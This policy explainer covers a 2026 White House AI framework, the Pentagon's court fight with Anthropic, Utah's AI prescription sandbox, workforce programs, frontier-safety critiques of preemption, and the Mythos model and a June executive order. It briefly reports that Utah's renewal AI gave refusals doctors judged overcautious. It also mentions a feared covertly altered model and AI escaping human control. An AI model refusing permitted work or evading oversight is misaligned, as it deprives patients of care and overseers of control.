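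Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower and covered national security systems. CGTN (2026) reported that no US company had publicly received this designation before.

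### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, Hegseth had made separate designations under two statutes.

| | San Francisco trial court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under a 2010 defense law, Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors | Designation under a 2018 procurement security law |
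| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to pause the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2-1, September 25 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She pointed to the Pentagon's own risk memo, which said the danger had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech.

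Lin did not believe that the Pentagon saw Anthropic as a saboteur. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk memo, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin also found that Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

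On September 3 Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He may have meant the designation under the 2018 law, which was not part of the case before Lin.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation three weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of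 Hegseth's job.

The two rulings cover different measures, so both can be in force at once. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but the government may not enforce Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on contractors. The judges' views of the speech claim are harder to reconcile.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

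### Speech or procurement

The government says the dispute is about who controls military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that this authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, a commander could reasonably want another supplier. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) agrees that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something does not automatically punish speech, but adds that Trump and Hegseth came close to admitting that Anthropic's views were part of the reason for the government's actions.

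The security argument weakened during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. This is possible, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a well-hidden change. But any AI supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models. That left the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which it justified largely by citing the company's public statements.

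Even a justified loss of trust doesn't explain the scale of the response. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Trump's order also covered agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, an independent mortgage regulator.

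### The charge of inconsistency

The White House asked Congress to outlaw ideological coercion of AI companies three weeks after Trump denounced one of them, Anthropic, as "woke" and banned it from government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) says that the administration "should heed its own advice" and calls the Anthropic case the "most egregious example of government jawboning in recent memory". The think tank supports the framework, which makes its criticism hard to dismiss as partisan, but it also filed a brief for Anthropic. Calvert's *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, criticizes both the "flimsy" security allegations and the officials' social media attacks.

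The White House could answer that section IV is about content, while the Pentagon wanted to change a contract. That is a fair reading of the text, and removing Anthropic's two limits would not in itself have changed any of Claude's answers. The critics have a stronger argument about the principle, because the government threatened a company with severe penalties and then cited its public statements as a reason to punish it.

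The JAWBONE Act might not have helped Anthropic either. The bill prohibits coercion aimed at changing a website's content moderation policy, but for AI systems it covers only coercion aimed at changing the information they provide or limiting who can interact with them. A rule about what the military may do with Claude doesn't clearly fit, and neither do Amodei's essays and interviews. If Congress wanted to cover a case like Anthropic's, it could extend the bill to AI companies' usage policies and to retaliation for what their executives say.

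## Support for innovation, small business and workers

Six of the White House's recommendations would offer help rather than set rules for AI companies, with two for innovation, one for small businesses and three for workers. The White House does not specify an amount of funding for any of them. The most contested is section V's request that Congress set up regulatory sandboxes, programs that let companies test a product under supervision with some rules waived.

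### How Utah's sandbox works

The White House does not say which rules an AI company could be exempt from in a sandbox, or for how long. Utah has run an AI sandbox since 2024. In its best-known test, software from Doctronic renews prescriptions, which normally only a licensed professional may do.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* describes how a company applies for relief. The company first tells the state which Utah laws hinder it, what relief it wants and what evidence it has that its product works. Officials then consult specialists and negotiate a contract. They signed the one with Doctronic in October 2025, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). In it, the state's licensing division promises not to punish Doctronic for letting its AI renew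 prescriptions, as long as the company follows agreed safeguards. Privacy laws still apply, and patients can still sue.

A patient running out of blood pressure pills verifies her identity, photographs the bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and her recent health. If the AI finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy, and otherwise it refers her to a doctor. It can renew about 190 medicines for up to 90 days, but it may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

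According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterward. After that, the contract requires them to check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must also send the state monthly reports.

### What the Utah test has shown

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's renewals. Doctors considered 31% of its refusals overly cautious.

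These results are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The American College of Physicians says a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The samples are also small, so even if doctors found no dangerous errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

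In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the test. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It later tightened requirements on health records and removed one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, slides the State of Utah prepared for the board, which also mention about 40 proposals for new tests. In October the state approved an AI that writes initial prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

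A sandbox is supposed to end with a decision about the law. Doctronic must submit a final report within 30 days of the end of its agreement, and the ordinary rules then apply again unless legislators change them. On November 24, Utah officials published a draft law for the 2027 session. It would allow AI to prescribe without meaningful review by a clinician only under a sandbox agreement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Doctronic would therefore need another agreement after its current one ends. The draft would also treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider in malpractice suits, and no agreement could waive that liability.

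Utah can waive only its own laws. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. A company could hardly build a national business on that signal, which is one argument for a federal sandbox.

### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Senator Cruz introduced the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) in September 2025, six months before the framework came out. Kratsios, whose office would run the bill's sandbox program, endorsed sandboxes at a hearing that day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. Legisletter's *S. 2750* shows that the bill was referred to committee the same day and lists no later action.

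| | Utah's agreement with Doctronic | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules a company can escape | State licensing and telehealth rules | Federal agencies' rules, but not statutes |
| Who decides | The state AI office and the licensing division | The agency, but Kratsios's office can overrule a refusal |
| Length | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 | Two years, renewable up to a total of 10 |
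| Grounds for ending it early | Any reason, by the state AI office or the company | The company breaks its terms and doesn't fix the problem |
| Customers' right to sue | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Suppose a company that sells AI software for reading X-rays wants relief from the FDA's quality-control rules. It applies to Kratsios's office, which forwards the application to the FDA within 14 days. The FDA then has 90 days to weigh the benefits against the risks, and can ask for 30 more. If the FDA misses the deadline, Kratsios's office may treat that as consent. If the FDA refuses, the company can appeal to Kratsios, who can approve the waiver himself.

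This appeal fits poorly with the White House's preference for relying on expert agencies, because it would let a policy office overrule them. The bill also might not help Doctronic, because a federal statute requires that a licensed practitioner prescribe certain drugs, and the program could not waive that statute.

### Do waivers remove protections?

Critics of sandboxes object that lawsuits compensate people only after they are hurt, when rules could have protected them beforehand. The SANDBOX Act preserves customers' existing rights to sue, but people generally can't sue to enforce the FDA's rules, so if the agency waives a rule, possibly no one else can enforce it. An injured patient could still sue for malpractice or product liability, but would face the usual difficulty of proving the claim.

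As safeguards, the bill requires companies to disclose that they are in the program and to report any harm within 72 hours. However, it defines "economic damage" as physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so savings lost by following an AI adviser's bad advice might not count. And if a product hurts people while its maker follows every term of the agreement, the bill gives no clear power to revoke the waiver before it expires.

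Supporters reply that existing rules also do harm when they keep out a useful product. In its proposal, Doctronic said all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient there who can't renew a prescription may stop taking her pills. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that laws on health care, legal services and finance were often written without autonomous AI in mind, and that changing them one at a time is too slow.

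More than 50 countries have sandboxes for financial services, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The best-known evidence comes from Britain, where economists found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. This shows that sandboxes help companies, but not that their customers were as safe as before.

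### Federal data and small businesses

The White House also wants Congress to pay for putting federal datasets into "AI-ready formats" for companies and universities. A scanned table of river levels, for example, is hard to train a model on until someone converts it to numbers with consistent units, dates and place names. Kraus names two bills with similar aims, the AI-Ready Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act, both introduced in March.

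The Protein Data Bank, a partly US-funded archive of protein structures in a standard format, is a good precedent for this. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Federal law has told agencies since 2019 to publish data in machine-readable form by default, so the proposal would mainly add funding. The White House does not say how to handle datasets about people, such as Medicare claims, in which a patient may be identifiable even without a name.

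In section II, the White House suggests "grants, tax incentives, and technical assistance programs" for small businesses. By April the House had passed three bills offering small businesses guidance on AI, but Kraus notes that none provides money. One such proposal, the AI for Main Street Act, would have the existing network of Small Business Development Centers advise companies on using AI.

Guidance may be a better choice than tax incentives. Many AI tools cost a bakery less per month than its internet connection, so its main difficulty is probably learning which ones are useful. Tax incentives also go to companies that would have bought the tools anyway. If 100 businesses claim a $500 credit and 80 would have adopted AI without it, the government pays $2,500 for each additional business that adopts AI.

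### Training and land-grant universities

In section VI, the White House asks Congress to use "non-regulatory methods" to make sure existing education and training programs, including apprenticeships, teach AI skills. The framework does not define the phrase, which presumably means funding and guidance rather than, for example, a law requiring employers to retrain workers they replace with AI. In August 2025, the Labor Department had already encouraged states to spend federal training grants on AI literacy.

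Results from earlier federal job training programs give reason for caution. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), a study for the Labor Department, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues randomly assigned about 35,000 job seekers to different levels of help. Those who could get money for training earned no more over the next 30 months than those offered only services such as career counseling.

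The evidence is more mixed on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) found that in the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less than similar workers outside the program. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient officials with those whose applications went to strict ones, and found that the program raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the annual gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because chance largely decided who got help and because it allows more time for training to raise earnings.

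*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that screen applicants and train them for jobs in a particular industry. The programs raised participants' earnings by more than 10%. This suggests Congress would do more good by training people for jobs employers are trying to fill than by adding AI lessons to every course.

The White House also wants land-grant institutions to offer technical assistance, demonstration projects and AI programs for young people. These are universities and colleges that Congress endowed, originally with federal land, to teach practical subjects such as agriculture. They already have advisers in most counties, who run the 4-H youth clubs and help farmers test new methods. An adviser could, for instance, show dairy farmers how AI detects a sick cow. This is a sensible use of an existing network,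 but it would do little for someone like a laid-off graphic designer in Chicago.

### What is known about AI and jobs

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. The count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting weak sales, or too low, because it misses companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off.

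Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. These gains may outnumber the announced layoffs, but few people who lost office jobs can become electricians without long training.

Research from 2025 on AI and employment reached different findings for different groups of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. Both findings can be right because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

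The White House asks Congress to expand research on "task-level workforce realignment", meaning changes in the tasks that make up a job. Suppose paralegals spend half their time drafting documents, and AI takes over most of that work. Their firm could lay off some of them, or keep them all and accept more cases. Employment statistics would show the layoffs but not their cause, and might show no change if the firm kept everyone. Kraus notes that the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, has the same focus. Hawley and the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner have proposed a more demanding bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

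### The case for measuring first

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the framework, calls the workforce section "perhaps the weakest" but defends the White House, arguing that better proposals are hard to find. It says that nobody knows how many jobs AI will affect or how soon, and that existing training programs have a poor record and were not designed for office workers. It therefore recommends better labor market data, including real-time indicators of AI's effects.

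That is a good reason to measure first, but not to put off planning a response. The White House does not say what finding would justify further action, and Congress could take years to pass a new program. Congress could shorten the delay by agreeing on a trigger in advance, as it has done for extended unemployment benefits, which add weeks of payments when a state's unemployment rate rises far enough.

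## What AI safety advocates said was missing

Only one of the framework's 27 recommendations is about preparing the government for the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It appears in section II, on communities. The White House wants Congress to ensure that "the appropriate agencies within the national security enterprise" have enough technical capacity to understand these models and any related national security issues. It also wants the agencies to make plans to "mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting the developers.

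AI safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help or an AI system that escapes human control. They thought a single recommendation on these risks was far too little. They objected that the White House proposed neither requiring developers to publish safety plans, test their models or report dangerous incidents, nor protecting employees who speak up.

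### Expertise without authority

According to Kraus, Kratsios later said that the administration wanted national security agencies to have "the expertise and the skills" to evaluate AI models. That suggests hiring more technical staff. Kraus adds that it is still unclear which agencies the White House meant and which threats it takes most seriously.

More expertise would be useful, because an agency that cannot test a model has to rely on what the developer tells it. CSET listed the proposal among those that might win support from both parties. The Foundation for American Innovation welcomed it as a reminder that AI poses real risks to national security, particularly from cyberattacks and in biology, but warned that it would work only if Congress paid for the specialists.

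The recommendation places no duty on developers. Suppose government analysts discover that a new model can break into power companies' control systems. They could warn the companies and ask the developer to add safeguards, but if the developer refused, the analysts would have no new authority to delay the release.

In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the agencies needed to learn more about AI, and thought the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had shown how little the Pentagon understood it. But he had "zero expectation" that the agencies would use the new expertise to deal seriously with the most important risks.

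### What CAISI could do in March 2026

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, already evaluated frontier models. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, CAISI's new duties were to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing, help companies develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers.

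A developer with such an agreement could let CAISI test a model before release and then fix any problems the tests found. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the unit in 2024. But CAISI could not demand access to a model, block its release after a worrying result, or fine anyone.

CAISI's position within the government was also weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress had not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, so a commerce secretary could change them without a vote. At a House hearing in January 2026, Kratsios agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Todd Young said Britain's AI Security Institute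 had ten times CAISI's staff and funding.

Carson's advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had welcomed CAISI's focus on security when Commerce renamed the center. Carson said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers now had to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". The White House did not mention CAISI in the framework. The framework's phrase "national security enterprise" may not include CAISI, which belongs to a civilian department, although the Foundation for American Innovation assumed that it did.

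### The four omissions

The missing measures serve different purposes. For example, a developer's engineers might find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

- **A published safety plan** tells outsiders what the company has promised to do in this situation, such as delaying the release until it has better safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway, people can see that it broke its promise.
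- **Required testing** makes the company look for the danger in the first place. An outside audit checks whether it looked properly and reported what it found.
- **Incident reporting** helps after something has gone wrong. If someone uses the model to try to make the virus, the government learns of it and can warn other developers.
- **Whistleblower protection** lets an engineer tell the government about the danger without losing her job. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and if no law requires safety testing, releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

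The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the framework, also noted that it lacks transparency rules, safety testing and whistleblower protection. The foundation wanted Congress to set national transparency and disclosure requirements "sooner rather than later".

Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* pointed out that Senator Blackburn had included reporting requirements for frontier developers in her rival draft. Republican opposition alone therefore can't explain why the framework left them out. Transformer also listed limits on advanced chip exports among the missing subjects, though that issue divides Republicans more deeply.

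The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had addressed more of these issues. Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI before the framework came out, praised the plan's proposals to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, improve security at AI companies, and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House AI Framework* (2026), a podcast recorded in April, Bullock called the framework a clear change of direction and attributed the change to the influence of David Sacks, who Bullock believed opposed acknowledging any risks from AI.

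That may be partly right, but the two documents also had different purposes. As CSET notes, the Action Plan was mainly for executive agencies, while the framework was a list of requests to Congress. The administration could keep working on the plan's safety proposals without mentioning them in the framework. But only Congress could give CAISI a permanent legal basis or a larger budget.

### Different positions on preemption

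The safety advocates agreed that the framework was inadequate, but they did not all reject preemption.

Carson opposed the framework, calling it "Mad Max for the AI industry" in MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, published on the day of the framework's release. On April 3, he urged Congress to reject it and pass enforceable federal safeguards that would preserve states' ability to act. Even a strong national standard would not have satisfied him if it stopped states from going further.

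Carson especially objected that states could no longer require companies to test a product before release. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while "prohibiting the testing of planes before they take off". The comparison is exaggerated, because the White House would not stop companies from testing their own models. It is also a better argument for federal rules than for state ones, since the federal government certifies that aircraft are safe. But Carson is right that lawsuits after a disaster are a poor substitute for testing beforehand.

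The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, was also hostile to the framework. In *Statement* (Jones, 2026), its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, said that a framework with preemption but "without meaningful guardrails isn't serious about protecting Americans". His wording does not rule out preemption combined with strong federal rules, but the background notes published with his statement call preemption "insanely unpopular", which suggests the institute was not seeking such a compromise.

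Mowshowitz praised the section on free speech and said he might accept a well-written bill based on the framework if it exempted state laws on frontier risks. In that case, he would not object to Congress overriding many other state AI laws. But he could not support the framework as written because it would override states "in the most important places" and offer "essentially nothing" in return.

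On the podcast, Bullock wanted a "serious deal" that exchanged some preemption of state laws for some federal policy, and thought the two should match in scope. Under such a deal, if Congress protected whistleblowers and required frontier developers to publish safety information, it could override state laws on those two subjects, but not state laws on self-driving cars.

Bullock also discussed a broader exchange that the policy analyst Dean Ball had proposed. Congress would create transparency rules slightly stronger than the states' and in return preempt four kinds of state law for three years, including those on algorithmic discrimination and pricing. Bullock liked that the proposal specified what it would preempt, but thought its "mental health" category was too broad and that even three years might be too long; three years before Bullock was writing, ChatGPT had not yet come out.

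### The central argument

The safety advocates' main argument against the framework has three premises:

1. State laws are the only binding rules in the United States written to prevent catastrophes from frontier models.
2. If Congress followed the framework, it would override those laws.
3. The White House proposes no binding federal rules to replace them.

If all three are true, passing a national AI law would leave the most powerful AI systems under weaker safety rules than before.

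*What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that most of the framework's sections call for new federal action, so the framework as a whole is not deregulatory. The exception is the development of frontier models, where the White House would stop states from regulating and also wants no new federal regulator. The center calls the result a "governance vacuum" for risks such as help with bioweapons, autonomous cyberattacks and AI behavior that nobody can control.

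The first premise is true, but these rules were few. Only one of them, California's SB 53, was in force when the framework came out, and it had taken effect less than three months earlier. A 2023 order by President Biden had required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the federal government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. American companies that sell there have to comply, but they report to EU officials rather than to the US government.

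The second premise is mostly true. Preemption would end the safety-plan duties, but incident reporting might survive. So might SB 53's whistleblower protection, because it regulates how a company treats its employees rather than how it builds a model. The loss could grow, because states could not respond to a new danger by requiring tests or audits of how companies build their models.

The framework mentions "industry-led standards", but companies can abandon voluntary standards. The NYU center cites Anthropic's overhaul of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. SB 53 would still allow a change like that, but it requires companies to publish the revised plan and explain why they changed it, whereas without the law they could weaken it quietly.

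### Is catastrophic risk a federal matter?

Supporters of the framework can reply that the federal government should handle catastrophic risk. A virus released in Nevada could spread to California, and California's officials lack the Pentagon's intelligence on foreign hackers. The White House gives a similar reason for barring states from regulating AI development. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees that the federal government is best placed to address AI threats to national security.

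Many critics accept this. Bullock thinks that in an ideal world the federal government would regulate frontier development, and the NYU center finds the case for preemption plausible. But they conclude that if only the federal government can deal properly with a danger, Congress should write rules for it rather than leave it unregulated.

Congress can add the missing standard itself, because nothing in the framework rules out a law that requires developers to publish safety plans. Congress could also give an existing agency the job of overseeing frontier models, so the NYU center goes too far when it says that the framework "forecloses" the debate over who should oversee them.

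Chilson also rejects the charge that the White House offers nothing in return for preemption, arguing that each section of the framework addresses an ongoing dispute in Congress. That is true of children's safety and copyright, but the bills he cites, such as KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, do not address catastrophic risks. On the April podcast, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics said the framework implies that the government will act when a problem needs regulation, and cited the government's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model that month.

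Bullock argues that Congress should not "preempt now, regulate later." While states can still pass their own laws, a company that dislikes them has a reason to accept federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Once Congress has blocked the states, any new federal rule would only burden the company. Congress would also lose the chance to learn from the states which rules work.

Bullock thinks some preemption laws don't need a federal replacement. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 cut federal regulation and stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". But Congress had decades of experience with air travel, chose a specific area to deregulate, and left most state aviation laws alone. Where it has preempted state rules more broadly, as with medical devices, it has had a detailed federal system to replace them.

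The weakness of this gradual approach is that Congress passes few laws. Bullock concedes that narrow, step-by-step preemption is harder in a polarized Congress, and that bad early rules can be hard to remove. Someone who fears overregulation by the states more than a catastrophe might therefore prefer to preempt them first. Bullock still wanted both parts of the exchange in one bill, but did not support every bill that had both. In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act was the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt too many state laws.

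## How Anthropic's Mythos model changed White House policy

On April 7, 2026, eighteen days after the White House released the framework, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In the framework, the White House had asked Congress for almost no rules on frontier models. By June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing these models before release. Ten days later, his administration issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

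### The announcement

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an intruder steal data or take over a computer. Finding the dangerous ones used to require rare expertise. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview needed a few weeks and almost no human direction to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some of the flaws had survived decades of human review. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, but an attacker who finds it first can exploit it until they fix it.

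Anthropic gave defenders a head start by letting 11 partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to check their software, along with more than 40 others that maintain important programs. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* points out that nothing obliged Anthropic to hold the model back. A less cautious company could have sold such a model to anyone. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities and also showed it first to selected companies and agencies, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

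### The White House response in April

Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. On April 17, administration officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk six weeks earlier, but GZERO Media reports that the White House sounded much more conciliatory, possibly because it wanted access to the model.

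Some agencies already had access to Mythos, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks. The NSA was using the model to look for flaws in government software, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, had no access as of late April. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that on April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders. Officials were therefore influencing who could use the model before any order set out a procedure for doing so.

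Mythos was probably not the only reason for the change. David Sacks had left the White House in March, and Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had taken over much of his AI work. A Pew survey found that about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites a source who said that one plan for testing models was already being developed before Anthropic's announcement.

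### Talk of mandatory review

In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models before their release. A working group of officials and technology executives would design the process, which might include a formal government review. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested something stricter, a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines.

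Officials were also discussing a separate plan to require the Pentagon to test the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments. A White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as "speculation".

Mandatory review seems never to have got beyond discussion. Under the draft order, developers could give the government access to a powerful model up to 90 days before release. CSIS says the draft proposed only voluntary sharing, and Lee adds that it expressly ruled out penalties, licensing and preclearance. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that covers AI compliance, instead describes the 90-day window as mandatory.

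On May 5, while these talks continued, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their powerful models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements.

### The canceled signing

The White House planned a ceremony to sign the order on May 21 and invited the heads of leading AI companies, but canceled it at the last minute. Lee reports that Sacks, who no longer worked at the White House, had called in the hours before the ceremony to pass on Silicon Valley's objections. Trump explained that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China".

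The industry's objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which would have let companies ignore the whole scheme. But companies may have doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. A developer that refused to share a model might worry about losing government contracts, and a 90-day delay is long when competitors release new models every few months.

Lee, a lawyer at Jones Walker, concluded on May 29 that federal AI safety regulation was "on indefinite hold". Four days later, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the one he had rejected (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The main difference was that the new order shortened the 90-day period to 30 days.

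### What the June 2 order requires

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives many instructions to federal agencies but none to AI developers.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security secretary, through CISA | Strengthen civilian federal networks and help hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | July 2 |
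| Treasury Department | Set up a clearinghouse, with willing companies, to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws | July 2 |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary scheme for developers | August 1 |
| NSA director | Decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" | None for each decision |
| Attorney general | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |
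| AI developers | Nothing; they may ask whether a model is covered and give the government early access | None |

Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", though they are often described as a review before public release. If a developer wants a group of banks to start testing a new model on September 30, it could give the government access from August 31, and the public might not get the model until months later. The developer could also offer a single day, because the order says "up to 30 days".

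The government would help the developer choose those trusted partners, whereas Anthropic had picked its own for Project Glasswing. Government involvement could extend access to smaller organizations that a technology company might overlook, such as rural hospitals, but it could also let officials favor companies they like.

Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know beforehand whether their model will be covered, because the tests are classified. The public also has no chance to comment on the criteria, as it normally would on a federal standard. Publishing a test of hacking ability could help hackers, but keeping it secret prevents outside experts from checking whether it is any good. The tests also measure only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

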